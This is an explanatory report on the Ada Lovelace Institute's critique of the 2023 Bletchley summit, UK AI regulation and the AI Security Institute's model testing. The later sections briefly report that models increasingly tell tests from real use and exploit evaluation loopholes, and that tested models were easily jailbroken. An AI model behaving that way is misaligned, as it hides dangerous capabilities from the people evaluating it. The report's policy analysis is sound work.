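# The Ada Lovelace Institute on the Bletchley AI Safety Summit and UK AI Regulation

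## The Institute, the white paper and the Bletchley summit

The Ada Lovelace Institute is a research body in London that studies how data and artificial intelligence affect people and society. In March 2023 the UK government published a white paper setting out its plan for regulating AI, and that November it hosted the first global summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park. The Institute welcomed the attention but wanted "AI safety" to cover the harms people already experience at work, at the bank and in public services, as well as the dangers of the most capable models. It also wanted stronger UK law to back whatever governments agreed internationally.

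The Nuffield Foundation, a charitable trust that pays for research on education, welfare and justice, set the Institute up in early 2018 and still funds it. Eight partners helped to found it: the British Academy, the Royal Society, the Royal Statistical Society, the Wellcome Trust, the Alan Turing Institute, the Nuffield Council on Bioethics, Luminate and techUK. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Our funders* page lists further money from the Arts and Humanities Research Council, Luminate and the Health Foundation. The Institute presents this backing as supporting its independence from government, universities and business, though techUK is a trade body for technology companies and the research council spends public money.

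The Ada Lovelace Institute's mission, according to its *About* page, is "to ensure that data and AI work for people and society". The Institute treats this as a question of who benefits from the technology and whether those benefits are justly distributed. Its objectives for 2025 to 2028, listed on the Nuffield Foundation's *Ada Lovelace Institute (Ada)* page, include work on AI in the public sector and on the incentives that companies and others have to manage AI risks.

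### How the white paper was meant to work

The government's plan was the UK government's *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation* (2023). It was a white paper, the British term for a document in which ministers set out a policy, often before they legislate. Michelle Donelan, then Secretary of State for Science, Innovation and Technology, presented it to Parliament on 29 March 2023. Britain had no general AI law at the time. A lender whose software scores applicants unfairly might break the Equality Act 2010, data protection law or the rules of the financial regulator, and companies had complained that this patchwork left them uncertain what they had to do. Ministers proposed to lay five principles across it:

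- Safety, security and robustness: an AI system should work reliably and securely throughout its life, and the people responsible for it should keep checking it for risks.
- Appropriate transparency and explainability: the people concerned should be able to learn how, when and why an organisation uses AI, and to understand how the system reaches its decisions, as far as the level of risk demands.
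- Fairness: a system should not undermine anyone's legal rights, discriminate unfairly or produce unfair results in a market.
- Accountability and governance: from design through to use, it should be clear which organisation answers for the system.
- Contestability and redress: a person whom an AI decision harms, or puts at material risk of harm, should be able to challenge it where appropriate. Redress means a way to complain, get a decision corrected or receive compensation.

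Existing regulators, such as the Financial Conduct Authority, would interpret the principles within their own fields and apply them with the powers they already had. The government gave the example of a fictional recruitment firm whose software shortlists job applicants and may disadvantage groups that employers have tended to pass over. Ministers would encourage the Equality and Human Rights Commission and the Information Commissioner's Office, which enforces data protection law, to write joint guidance with the inspectorate for employment agencies. The firm would learn from that guidance what to disclose, how to look for bias and how to let a rejected applicant object.

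The scheme applied to uses of AI, regardless of the underlying technology. A customer service chatbot for an online clothing shop would face lighter regulation than a similar chatbot used in medical diagnosis.

The UK government planned no new AI regulator and, at first, no new law, because ministers feared that "rigid and onerous" requirements would hold back innovation. They expected to ask Parliament later to require regulators to have "due regard" to the principles, but would not do so if monitoring showed that the scheme worked without this duty. Until then, each regulator could decide how much weight to give each principle. The government said explicitly that the principle of contestability and redress would create no new rights or routes to redress at this stage. It also left liability rules unchanged, judging it too soon to decide who in a supply chain should be legally responsible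 for an AI product.

Central functions inside government would coordinate this work. Officials would keep a register of AI risks across the whole economy, scan for new ones, check for inconsistencies in how regulators interpret the principles, and assess whether the framework was working. They would also inform businesses and the public, keep the UK's approach compatible with rules abroad, and support a "sandbox", in which regulators help companies bring unfamiliar products to market.

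The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Regulating AI in the UK* (July 2023), which made 18 recommendations for strengthening the government's plan, credited the government with taking up ideas from the Institute's 2021 report *Regulate to innovate*. These included the central functions and a common set of statutory rules for regulators to apply. The credit was generous on the statutory rules, since the principles initially had no legal force.

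### From foundation models to frontier AI

The white paper also discussed foundation models but proposed little for them. A foundation model is a large AI model, such as GPT-4, that a developer trains on a vast amount of data and that other companies can build into many different products. A House of Lords Library (2023) briefing for peers added that such a model can perform tasks that nobody explicitly trained it to do. A search engine, a medical device and a legal service may all rely on the same model, so a defect in it can affect all three. The model itself, however, is unlikely to fall fully within any one regulator's remit.

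Ministers acknowledged the difficulty but thought it "premature" to take specific action. They suggested one possible later measure, a legal requirement to report models trained with more than a certain amount of computing power. They cited existential risk from artificial general intelligence (AI that could match people at any intellectual task) as an example of the "high impact but low probability" dangers that the central risk function would monitor.

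Within a month, on 24 April, Donelan and Rishi Sunak, the prime minister, announced £100 million for a Foundation Model Taskforce in the UK government's *Initial £100 million for expert taskforce*. The government had first made the taskforce public in March and modelled it on the country's Covid-19 vaccine taskforce. Its first brief was as much about industry as safety. It was to build "sovereign" British capability, invest in infrastructure and public procurement, and launch pilots in public services within six months, while also working on the safety and reliability of the models.

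Safety then became the government's priority. In June it announced the summit and appointed Ian Hogarth, a technology investor, to chair the taskforce. On 7 September ministers renamed it the Frontier AI Taskforce. The UK Parliament's *UK Artificial Intelligence Policy Update* (2023), a written statement from ministers, said the new name recognised the taskforce's role in evaluating systems that could threaten public safety and global security. The statement named seven advisers, including the AI scientist Yoshua Bengio and three people who held intelligence or national security posts, one of them the director of GCHQ, the signals intelligence agency.

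Work on the white paper had continued. The central risk function was operating, and more than 400 individuals and organisations had responded to the consultation. But ministers delayed their reply until after the summit so that they could take its outcomes into account.

The term "frontier AI" set the summit's scope. The UK government's *Introduction to the AI Safety Summit*, published on 25 September 2023, defines it as "highly capable general-purpose AI models" that can perform many different kinds of task and are at least as capable as the most advanced models of the day. Most frontier models are foundation models, but a foundation model well behind the leaders would not qualify as frontier. Because the definition is relative, the models it covers change as the best models improve. The government set no threshold and wrote that it was still working to identify where the frontier lay.

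Within that scope, ministers chose two kinds of risk, misuse and loss of control. Misuse includes using AI to help carry out a biological or cyber attack. Loss of control is the danger that an advanced system might not act in line with human values and intentions. A few narrow systems (those that perform one specific task) were also in scope if they had dangerous capabilities.

The summit brought world leaders together to discuss frontier AI. The UK government left misinformation, bias, discrimination and mass automation to other forums, arguing that existing international processes and each country's domestic policy were better places to address them. For the UK, it pointed to the white paper, which meant that these everyday harms were covered by a set of principles without statutory force.

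Yet the same document describes AI safety broadly, as preventing and mitigating harms from AI, whether physical, psychological or economic, and whether they affect one person or the whole world. The government's stated idea of safety was therefore close to the one the Institute wanted, but the agenda for the two-day summit was much narrower.

The government had published the agenda's five objectives on 4 September. It wanted a shared understanding of frontier risks and the need for action, and a process for international collaboration. It also wanted to settle what measures individual organisations should take, and where countries might do research together, including on model evaluation (testing what a model can do) and new standards. Lastly, it hoped to show how safe development would let people use AI for good around the world.

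### The two days at Bletchley Park

About 150 representatives attended the summit on 1 and 2 November 2023, according to the UK government's *Chair's Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023). The organisers had planned for around 100. Twenty-eight countries, including the United States and China, took part, as did the European Union. The guest list included 40 "industry and related organisations", 20 of them headquartered in the US, according to UKTN's *US firms dominate AI Safety Summit attendees* (2023).

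The Institute had a place at the summit. The UK government's official list, *AI Safety Summit* (2023), includes it under "academia and civil society", along with the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against bias in AI, and the Centre for AI Safety, best known for its warnings about human extinction. Before the summit, the government also arranged four events with the Alan Turing Institute, the British Academy, techUK and the Royal Society, all founding partners of the Ada Lovelace Institute.

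On the first day, the governments agreed a joint statement, published by the UK government as *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023). Its gravest warning is that the most significant capabilities of frontier AI models have "potential for serious, even catastrophic, harm, either deliberate or unintentional". The governments were concerned about both intentional misuse and problems of control. They were especially concerned about cybersecurity and biotechnology, and also worried that frontier systems might amplify disinformation.

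Everyday harms appear earlier in the text, in stronger language than the summit's agenda would suggest. The governments observed that AI is already used in housing, employment, education, health and justice, and that it poses significant risks there. They said that issues including human rights, transparency, fairness, accountability, bias mitigation, privacy and data protection need attention, called them all "critically important" and affirmed the urgency of addressing them.

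The governments welcomed the efforts of existing international forums on fairness, bias and rights, but made more specific commitments on frontier AI. They agreed to build a shared scientific understanding of its risks and to develop policies in their own countries that include safety testing and more transparency from developers. None of these commitments is legally binding.

The UK government, as chair, recorded that summit participants "expressed a range of views as to which risks should be prioritised". Some suggested that wider social effects might themselves pose an urgent threat to democracy, human rights and equality. Several thought that companies' voluntary commitments would eventually need a legal or regulatory footing. The countries also backed a report on the state of the science, with Bengio leading the writing, and South Korea and France agreed to host the next summits.

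A smaller group met on the second day to discuss testing. The UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023) lists ten countries and the European Union, along with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and other developers. It does not list China, which had joined the Declaration the day before. The participants agreed that frontier models should be tested for risks to national security, safety and society before and after deployment. Governments would "plan" to invest in testing capacity, depending on their circumstances, and the companies would support independent evaluation of their next models. The agreement was voluntary and did not legally require companies to hand over models or withhold those that did badly.

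Britain's own contribution was a public body to carry out such tests, the AI Safety Institute (AISI), which Sunak launched on 2 November. It was renamed the AI Security Institute in February 2025. The UK government confirmed in *Prime Minister launches new AI Safety Institute* that Hogarth would stay on as chair. AISI inherited the taskforce's safety research and evaluations, but Markson (2023) reported in *Government AI taskforce to become an institute* that the search for uses of AI in the public sector would remain with the science department.

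The UK government's *AI Safety Institute* overview gives AISI's mission as to "minimise surprise to the UK and humanity" from rapid advances in AI. Its initial remit was broad. Ministers told Parliament on 9 November 2023 that it would explore all the risks, "from social harms including bias and misinformation" to the loss of control over AI (UK Parliament, *Update on the AI Safety Summit*). It relied on the commitments companies had made at the summit to get access to models before release. In February 2024 it published a list of the tests it was developing and the risks it would measure, according to its *Fourth progress report*.

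Ministers also promised on 9 November to answer the white paper consultation by the end of the year. They did so in February 2024.

### Timeline, March 2023 to February 2024

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 29 March 2023 | The government publishes the white paper |
| 24 April 2023 | Sunak and Donelan announce £100 million for the Foundation Model Taskforce |
| June 2023 | The government announces the summit and appoints Hogarth to chair the taskforce |
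| July 2023 | The Institute publishes *Regulating AI in the UK* |
| 4 September 2023 | The government sets five objectives for the summit |
| 7 September 2023 | Ministers rename the taskforce the Frontier AI Taskforce |
| 1 November 2023 | Twenty-eight countries and the EU agree the Bletchley Declaration |
| 2 November 2023 | Ten countries, the EU and leading developers agree on model testing; Sunak launches AISI |
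| February 2024 | The government responds to the white paper consultation; AISI sets out its approach to evaluations |

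## Why the Institute wanted a broader meaning of AI safety

On 7 September 2023, eight weeks before the summit, the Institute published its case for a wider agenda. Davies and Birtwistle (2023), in *Seizing the ‘AI moment’*, began by pointing out that "AI safety" was not an established term and that people disagreed about which risks it covered. Many classifications of AI harm exist. Theirs had four groups:

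- Accidental harms happen when a system fails or behaves in a way nobody expected. A self-driving car crashes, or software that sifts job applications discriminates against some of the applicants.
- Misuse harms happen when somebody uses a system maliciously, for example to produce misinformation with ChatGPT.
- Supply chain harms arise from the way companies build AI. Poor working conditions, environmental damage and the improper use of personal data all belong here.
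- Structural harms are changes that AI brings to society, politics or the economy, such as a handful of companies coming to dominate a market.

The summit's two subjects were misuse and loss of control. Loss of control counts as a kind of accident in this scheme, so the agenda covered two of the four groups, and only the most serious cases in each.

### The arguments of September 2023

Davies and Birtwistle thought that all four groups could reasonably come within a global safety regime. They based one argument on how people use the word "safety" elsewhere. In medicine, air travel and food, they wrote, safety has to do with public trust and with protecting things people value. Their examples were whether passengers feel safe to fly and whether food will stay affordable. They argued that AI safety should be just as broad because AI was becoming a core part of digital infrastructure. The argument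 assumes that people depend on AI, or soon will, roughly as they depend on food and aircraft. It also assumes that safety in those fields is that broad, which is doubtful for food prices, since most people would call them a cost-of-living problem. But the comparison holds without that example, because people expect a food regulator to deal with ordinary dirty kitchens as well as mass poisonings, rather than leave the kitchens to other forums.

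Ministers also defined safety broadly, so the dispute was over the agenda. Davies and Birtwistle argued that a definition based mainly on extreme risks would in practice exclude every existing AI system from international governance, and would direct attention and money only to dangers that were still speculative. That follows only if no existing system carried an extreme risk and international work was limited to what the definition covered.

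The view that no existing system carried such a risk was reasonable in September 2023 but is harder to defend now. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), the scientific review that grew out of the summit, records that several companies added safeguards to models they released in 2025 because testing could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons. A definition based on extreme risk would therefore cover some products already on the market, but it would still exclude the software that sifts job applications.

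Davies and Birtwistle distinguished AI harms that were "well-evidenced", such as the tendency of certain systems to reproduce bias, from those that were "difficult or impossible to prove", such as the possibility that powerful AI might threaten the existence of human society. They did not call the claim of existential risk false or tell governments to ignore it. They also classed possible mass unemployment from automation as difficult or impossible to prove, so their distinction does not separate everyday concerns from extreme ones. Some of the structural harms that the Institute wanted on the agenda are also unproven. Difficulty of proof does not show that a danger is unlikely or that preparing for it would be a waste.

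The article also argued that governments did not have to choose between kinds of risk. Safety "need not be a zero-sum game" because testing before release, greater accountability for the main companies in the supply chain, and a say for the public would help with many of them. This is probably the article's most important point for anyone who takes extreme risks seriously, because it means the broader approach could help with those risks too. This depends on whether the same institutions can deal with very different risks. That seems right for a legal duty to disclose faults, since a regulator could use it against both a biased lending model and a dangerous chemistry assistant. It is less clear for testing, because the people who can judge whether a model gives useful advice on growing a virus are rarely the people who can judge whether a benefits system treats disabled claimants fairly,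 and an agency with a fixed budget has to decide whom to hire.

Davies and Birtwistle accepted "frontier AI" as convenient shorthand and welcomed public investment in understanding the most advanced systems, but they objected to basing regulation on the term. There was no agreed test for whether a model was at the frontier, some in the industry claimed that no model then in use qualified, and a frontier by its nature moves. Their premise is that a rule needs a stable and measurable target. That is true of legal obligations, but a looser term is adequate for a two-day meeting.

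Nicole Wheeler, a University of Birmingham researcher who works on biosecurity, shared this worry even though she called the summit's direction appropriate in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to the UK AI Safety Summit*. Her one misgiving was the move from "foundation" to "frontier" models. She feared that governments might relax the restrictions on a capable model once somebody developed a significantly more advanced one, even though the older model would be no less dangerous.

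Davies and Birtwistle also argued, citing the Institute's research, that risk depends heavily on the setting in which a system is used and does not simply rise with its technical capability. A system far behind the frontier can do unexpected harm when an organisation puts it to a new use without testing it or consulting the people it affects. A definition of safety that covers only whether a system works reliably in a laboratory will miss such harm. The argument depends on much of the risk coming from deployment, though capability can matter too. It fits discrimination in hiring very well but biological weapons less well, because there the danger comes mostly from what the model can do and who can get hold of it.

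Finally, the Institute asked "safety for whom, and from what?" Deepfake pornography overwhelmingly harms women, and poor labour practices in the AI supply chain fall mainly on low-income workers in the Global South. Other groups may not notice these harms, or may even gain from the same technology, so which harms people judge "significant" depends on their position. The Institute therefore concluded that affected people must take part in governing AI, through consumer groups, trade unions and organisations representing marginalised groups. It said these bodies should attend the summit and have a place in any lasting international institution, possibly with a formal role in setting or scrutinising policy.

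The argument from unequal harm to participation assumes that people who do not bear a harm tend to overlook it, and that those who do bear it would change the decision if they took part. The first assumption is easy to believe. For the second, the Institute offered precedents for such a role, but admitted that many observers think these arrangements give civil society organisations too little power or have achieved only limited results. Including an organisation that speaks for affected people is also different from including those people themselves.

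### The communique from Bletchley Park

During the week of the summit, Birtwistle, then the Institute's associate director for law and policy, told the Science Media Centre that governments did not need better evidence to justify regulation. His reason was that researchers had been documenting the effects of AI, and ways to manage them, for over a decade. He wanted companies to commit to mitigating "all AI harms – not just those at the frontier".

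The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Post-Summit civil society communique* (2023), which despite its title is dated 1 November, the summit's first day, makes the same point. Its twelve signatories had all taken part in the summit. They pointed to software that influences workers' pay, automated decisions about social benefits, biometric systems in schools and at borders, and computer vision in medical diagnosis. They said governments should start by enforcing the laws that already applied to such systems and add new rules where those laws fell short.

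The signatories set three priorities for any international effort, including any new institute that might emerge from the summit. Researchers should study AI where people use it as well as in the laboratory, and be willing to ask whether AI is the right tool at all. Research that informs policy should be independent of industry. Regulators and researchers should set the terms on which evaluators get access to data, and companies should not be able to "assign and mark their own homework". Governments should act on problems they already knew how to tackle without waiting for more research. The signatories thought the existing evidence justified mandatory transparency and testing.

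The communique went further than the September article, in which Davies and Birtwistle had argued that one set of institutions could serve present and future risks. Its signatories argued that regulating present systems was "critical groundwork" for future ones, since a society without the laws, powers and institutions to deal with today's problems would be unprepared for tomorrow's. How much that groundwork helps depends on how similar the problems turn out to be. A regulator with experience of investigating technology companies would surely be better placed in a crisis than one without, but experience with hiring software would teach it very little about containing an AI agent that had escaped from a test.

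They also complained that the government had invited only a small part of the civil society organisations working on AI, and described themselves as "a limited few" who could not speak for the communities AI affects. They asked in particular for more voices from outside the Global North, and warned that treating a narrow section of the industry as the main experts on AI risk would concentrate power further. Some of the missing discussion took place at the AI Fringe, a separate series of events in London and around the UK that October and November, which set out to include groups that debates about AI had tended to leave out. The Institute helped to edit the report on the events.

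Seven of the signatories were organisations: the Institute, the AI Now Institute, the Algorithmic Justice League, the Center for Democracy & Technology, the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, RealML and Responsible AI UK. The other five were Alondra Nelson, Camille Francois, Chinasa Okolo, Deborah Raji and Marietje Schaake.

The Centre for Long-Term Resilience (CLTR) was a surprising signatory of the communique. It is a London think tank that works on resilience to extreme risks, including engineered pandemics and the gradual handover of important decisions to AI. It draws on the academic study of existential risk and on some of the ideas of effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out where effort does the most good. CLTR was founded on the complaint that policymakers attend to immediate issues at the expense of long-term ones, which is close to the reverse of the communique's complaint.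 Yet it joined the call for governments to prioritise the full range of risks, including those already affecting the public. Its signature shows that an organisation devoted to extreme risks could endorse the Institute's position, but not how many people who worry about such risks would have agreed, or how CLTR would have divided a budget.

### Testing a model and testing a product

By May 2024 AISI had been working for six months, and the United States, Japan and Singapore had set up similar bodies. All of them relied mainly on model evaluation. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Safety first?*, published on 17 May 2024, said that evaluation had some value for exploring what models can do, but could not establish that a model, or a product built on one, was safe for people in real conditions. The Institute gave three reasons.

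One reason was that the existing tests were weak. The two main methods were benchmarking, which scores a model on a standard set of questions, and red teaming, in which people attack a system to find its faults. A developer can inflate a model's results by training it on the benchmark's questions or by choosing tests on which it does well. The Institute added that existing methods were particularly poor at detecting effects on minority communities.

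The Institute also warned that the model AISI tests may not be the one people use. Small changes to a product can alter its behaviour unpredictably and even override its safety features. AISI might examine one version while the company puts a different one into products that serve billions of people, which the Institute called "bait-and-switch".

The remaining reason, which the Institute thought the most fundamental, repeats the September argument that a model's safety depends on the context in which it is used. When a regulator assesses a cancer drug, it knows fairly well who will take the drug and for what, so it can weigh the benefits against the side effects and refuse a drug that does not work. GPT-4 has no definite use. A developer might build a homework helper on it, or a tool for summarising medical notes, and testing GPT-4 alone reveals little about how nurses will behave once they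 start to trust the summaries. The contrast is slightly overdrawn, because doctors do prescribe drugs for purposes that no regulator has approved, although those drugs still have at least one approved purpose.

The Institute drew a second comparison with medicines. Drug companies must meet standards set by a regulator, which decides whether a product goes on sale, whereas AISI needed companies' consent even to see a model. Press reports said that three of the four leading developers had not given AISI the early access they had promised. Where it did get access, it could usually send the model questions and read the answers, but could not see the training data.

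Computer Weekly's *UK AI Safety Institute to open San Francisco branch* reported the critique alongside AISI's first published results, in which all five unnamed models were highly vulnerable to basic "jailbreaks", or tricks for getting round a model's safeguards. AISI did not dispute the critique's central point, and wrote that its work "does not provide any assurance that a model is 'safe' or 'unsafe'". The Ada Lovelace Institute's objection is therefore best read as a warning to governments that might treat model evaluation as a safety check. It does not apply to the more modest use of such tests to discover dangers, because a model found to be capable of helping with a cyber attack has that capability whatever product it ends up in.

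The Ada Lovelace Institute published its fuller research, *Under the radar?*, in July 2024. The report draws on a literature review and interviews with 16 experts from AI developers, testing companies, universities and civil society, so its findings are informed opinion rather than measurements. It found that affected communities had little part in designing or running tests, and that current evaluations seemed to serve corporate needs or academic curiosity more than the public interest. Among other remedies, it suggested that regulators require public participation in creating the tests.

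The researchers also ranked the possible uses of evaluation by how workable each was at the time. Exploring risks came first, investigating a particular company or model second, and mandatory testing before a product goes on sale last. But the Institute had said in the May article that testing means little unless a regulator can refuse approval. By its own ranking, then, the tests were least ready for the use it most wanted, though it was confident that effort and money could overcome many of the problems.

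### How testing has changed since 2024

The AI Security Institute's (AISI's) methods have moved some way towards the Ada Lovelace Institute's view. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, states that it had studied more than 30 advanced systems, and some of its studies observed people using the models. In one, non-experts wrote laboratory protocols for recovering a virus, and those who used a leading model had 4.7 times the odds of producing a feasible protocol compared with those who had only the internet. AISI also runs randomised trials to measure whether users become emotionally dependent on AI, and it studies the use of AI in critical sectors. In June 2026 it released RealityTest, which checks in five languages whether a system admits to being an AI when asked in the ways real users ask.

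AISI's evaluations still fall short of testing a finished product in use. The methods it lists do not include a trial in a hospital, bank or benefits office, and it cautions that its evaluations leave out some of the factors that determine a capability's real-world effect. Ministers made the same reservation in the UK Government's announcement of the results, *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*: "These are controlled tests, not real-world use".

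Newer evidence supports the Institute's claim that the version matters. Developers often wrap a model in a "scaffold", software that lets it use tools or break a task into steps. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026) reports that measured safety can differ by about 5 to 20 percentage points depending on the format of the test, and that testing a model without the scaffold misrepresents how safe it will be as an agent. Scaffolds also affect capability. The AI Security Institute found that, in late 2024, the best scaffolds raised the average success rate on a set of software engineering problems by almost 40 per cent over the best models with minimal scaffolding.

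In its May article, the Institute worried about companies gaming tests but did not discuss models doing so. Bengio and colleagues report that models now more often distinguish a test from real use and exploit loopholes in evaluations, so a dangerous capability could go unnoticed before release. They conclude that reliable testing before deployment has become harder.

Meanwhile, their review has come to cover fewer of the Institute's concerns. The 2025 edition covered bias, privacy, copyright and environmental effects. The 2026 edition, which the Institute helped to review, omits these topics to concentrate on frontier risks, leaving wider concerns to other bodies such as a United Nations scientific panel. It still has chapters on jobs and human autonomy, which the Institute would class as structural.

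Access to models has changed least. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) reports that in September 2026 the White House asked leading American developers to withhold new models from the AI Security Institute (AISI) until US agencies had finished their own reviews. AISI waited 17 days to regain access. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) reported at the time that Anthropic had already declined to submit another model within the previous month. In October, AISI said in *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) that it was "not seeking to mandate requirements" for developers. MPs on the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee took a different view in November. Their report, *Guardrails for growth* (2026), named ten gaps in the UK's framework for AI safety, including the lack of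 independent verification of companies' safety claims. The signatories at Bletchley Park had asked for such verification three years earlier.

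## What the Institute proposed for UK regulation

The Institute had asked for legal powers over AI developers before AISI existed. Its policy briefing of 18 July 2023, a shorter companion to *Regulating AI in the UK*, kept the main parts of the white paper: the five principles, the central functions and the reliance on existing regulators. But the Institute objected that ministers were giving regulators a new job without the law, money or institutions to do it. It also thought the summit's success depended on fixing this, because international agreements were unlikely to change companies' behaviour unless countries had strong laws of their own.

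The Institute set three tests for the government's plan, and its 18 recommendations fall under them. The first, coverage, was whether the principles would apply throughout the economy. The second, capability, concerned the powers and resources of regulators and of the other bodies that hold companies to account. The third, urgency, concerned timing, because the Institute expected companies to have built risky new models into everyday products by mid-2024, when the first version of the government's framework was due.

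| Test | Aim | Recommendations |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage | Stronger rights | (1) Rethink the data protection bill then before Parliament; (2) review existing rights and legislate where they fall short; (3) publish one clear statement of people's rights |
| Coverage | Redress | (4) Explore an AI ombudsman |
| Coverage | Gaps between regulators | (5) Explain how the principles will work where no single regulator is in charge |
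| Capability | Powers | (6) Put a statutory duty on regulators; (7) explore common powers, including ex ante powers over developers; (8) clarify liability |
| Capability | Money | (9) Fund regulators much better |
| Capability | Outside scrutiny | (10) Create funded channels for civil society organisations; (11) support their work locally; (12) develop standards and independent assessment |
| Urgency | Law | (13) Find parliamentary time for a law on foundation models; (14) review the enforcement of existing law |
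| Urgency | Information | (15) Run pilot projects to track AI; (16) make developers report to government |
| Urgency | Direction | (17) Broaden the summit; (18) consider public investment in AI |

In several of its most important proposals, the Institute asked ministers only to "explore" or "review" an idea, so the briefing was more a list of questions for the government to consider than a draft law.

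### Gaps in coverage

No regulator has overall responsibility for recruitment and employment, central government's benefits and tax work, or much of retail. The Ada Lovelace Institute commissioned a law firm, AWO, to examine what this meant for people in three hypothetical cases. In the first, a lender used biometric data (measurements of the body, such as a face or voice) to assess a mortgage application. AWO thought the applicant would struggle to discover any harm, but once they had, could rely on the Financial Conduct Authority's rules and a free ombudsman. In the second, a worker whose employer used AI to manage shifts was worse off. The Information Commissioner's Office and the Equality and Human Rights Commission were unlikely to prevent the harm, and AWO considered it impractical for the worker to enforce what rights they had. In the third, a government chatbot gave harmful advice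 to a benefits claimant, who could at least appeal.

These are one firm's opinions, and AWO assumed that Parliament would pass the data protection bill as it then stood. But its main finding was that the two general regulators lacked the powers, resources and information to protect people reliably, which was true with or without the bill.

The Institute proposed an AI ombudsman to take complaints from consumers, workers and citizens. The ombudsman would help settle complaints or direct people to the right regulator, and would tell the government what kinds of harm people were reporting. The Institute suggested starting with a pilot. It pointed out that businesses were about to get an advisory service to guide them through the rules, while the public had nothing similar. It did not say whether the ombudsman's decisions would bind companies.

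An ombudsman can help only people who suspect that an AI system has harmed them, so the Institute also wanted people to have a right to meaningful information about decisions that AI made or helped to make. An ombudsman only for AI would still be a little odd, since it could help an applicant rejected by software but not one rejected by a prejudiced manager. For areas without a regulator, the Institute suggested widening an existing regulator's remit or creating a "backstop regulator" linked to the ombudsman.

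### Powers, liability and money

Some regulators had warned the government that they might lack the legal basis to consider the principles. The Institute feared that others would have to set the principles aside whenever these conflicted with duties Parliament had already given them. It therefore wanted regulators to have a statutory duty regarding the principles. The Institute thought the duty ministers had in mind, to have "due regard" to the principles, was too weak, because a regulator could meet it by telling the government that it had thought about them. It wanted regulators to report their progress to Parliament against set targets and to publish data on it. It also wanted ministers to have to respond whenever a regulator found a risk that nobody was managing properly.

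Regulators' powers also varied. Education regulators, for instance, could not compel organisations to publish data. The Institute asked ministers to consider a common set of powers, including powers to demand information and ex ante powers, which let a regulator set conditions on a product before it reaches the market. Many UK regulators examine technology only when somebody sells or uses it. By then, several contracts may separate the seller or user from the company that built the underlying model, which is often best placed to correct a fault.

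A developer with a strong market position can also write those contracts so that its customers bear the liability. The Institute wanted the law to give responsibility to the companies best able to prevent a harm. It also made the commercial argument that British firms mostly adapt or use other companies' models, so liability pushed down the supply chain tends to fall on them. The Institute did not propose a rule for dividing liability, which is difficult because a fault may lie in the model, in another company's changes to it, or in the way an employer used it.

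The Institute expected AI regulation to need funding on a similar scale to that for nuclear power, aviation, medicines, road and rail, where regulation cost tens of millions of pounds a year or more.

The Institute proposed giving civil society organisations formal ways to take part in the work of regulators, the taskforce and the summit, with public funding to do so. It drew on the example of Open Banking, the scheme that lets customers share their bank data with other firms. The scheme's organisers were praised for appointing civil society experts but criticised for not funding them. The Institute warned that without public money, poorer groups would not take part, and some groups that did might depend on large companies for their income.

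### Early notice of new models

The Institute thought that ex ante powers, liability rules and compulsory transparency would probably all need an Act of Parliament, so it wanted ministers to set aside time for one immediately. Companies could start reporting sooner, under contracts. Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic had already promised the government early or priority access to their models. The Institute suggested building on this by requiring them, and similar companies, to tell the government when they began large training runs. This would give officials some warning of a more capable model, and was probably the proposal most useful to people worried about extreme risks.

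Developers would also provide access to training data, the results of their internal audits and information about their supply chains. These duties would cover all "powerful" foundation models available in the UK. The Institute chose "powerful" to avoid the problems with "frontier", but the word is no easier to define, and the Institute gave no threshold for what counts as a powerful model or a large training run.

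The Institute suggested that, while Parliament prepared a law, the taskforce could build up the government's own knowledge through a national register of AI failures, tests of products in settings such as medical diagnosis, and regular monitoring of computing power. It also favoured some public investment in more modest AI projects, such as data tools for local councils, but not in a British rival to GPT-4, which it doubted would be worth the cost.

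### An illustration: a rejected job applicant

A fictional case in the UK government's February 2024 response to the consultation can illustrate the difference these proposals would make. An accountancy firm, Count Your Pennies Ltd, buys a recruitment tool from a British company, Quantum Talent Technologies. The tool shortlists candidates from their application forms, using a foundation model that a company outside the UK trained on biased employment records. Ms Smith is clearly suitable for a job at the firm but is not shortlisted. She gets no satisfactory explanation and files a discrimination claim.

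Under the white paper, that claim is her main recourse, and she has to pursue it herself. Liability usually falls only on Count Your Pennies, the accountancy firm, which probably understands the tool least. Quantum might share it in limited circumstances, such as if its contract required it to obey equality law. The Information Commissioner's Office could take action against Count Your Pennies for handling her data unfairly, and the Equality and Human Rights Commission could take an interest, but both have the whole economy to cover. Nobody has a clear way to make the foreign developer correct the model, which may already be inside other recruitment tools. The government acknowledged that the companies most able to deal with such a problem might have no incentive to do so.

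Under the Institute's scheme, more people could act, and some could act earlier. The developer would have to give regulators access to its training data, so an inspector might find the biased records. A regulator with ex ante powers could require Quantum to test the tool for discrimination before selling it. After her rejection, Ms Smith could demand an explanation and complain to the ombudsman, perhaps with help from a trade union. If other candidates complained about tools built on the same model, the ombudsman could alert the regulators. New liability rules might let her get compensation from Quantum or the developer.

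The scheme could still fail in several ways. A general-purpose model has so many uses that an inspector might never check it for bias in hiring, and a British judgment is hard to enforce against a foreign developer with no assets in the country. The ombudsman looks like the most dependable part of the scheme because it would start from harms that people have already noticed.

### The government's reasons for waiting

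In their February 2024 response, ministers accepted that the developers of the most capable general-purpose models had the least clear legal responsibilities, though their systems posed some of the greatest risks. They also accepted that every country would eventually have to legislate, but only "once understanding of risk has matured". They said binding rules introduced too soon could miss the real dangers, go out of date or stifle innovation.

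The government said it would introduce new binding rules only if it doubted that companies would carry out voluntary measures effectively, concluded that existing legal powers could not deal with the risks, and was confident that the rules would reduce those risks significantly without unduly dampening innovation and competition. It also put off the statutory duty on regulators, arguing that leaving the principles without legal force offered "critical adaptability". Instead, it asked 14 regulators to publish their plans for AI by 30 April and announced £10 million to develop regulators' skills and tools.

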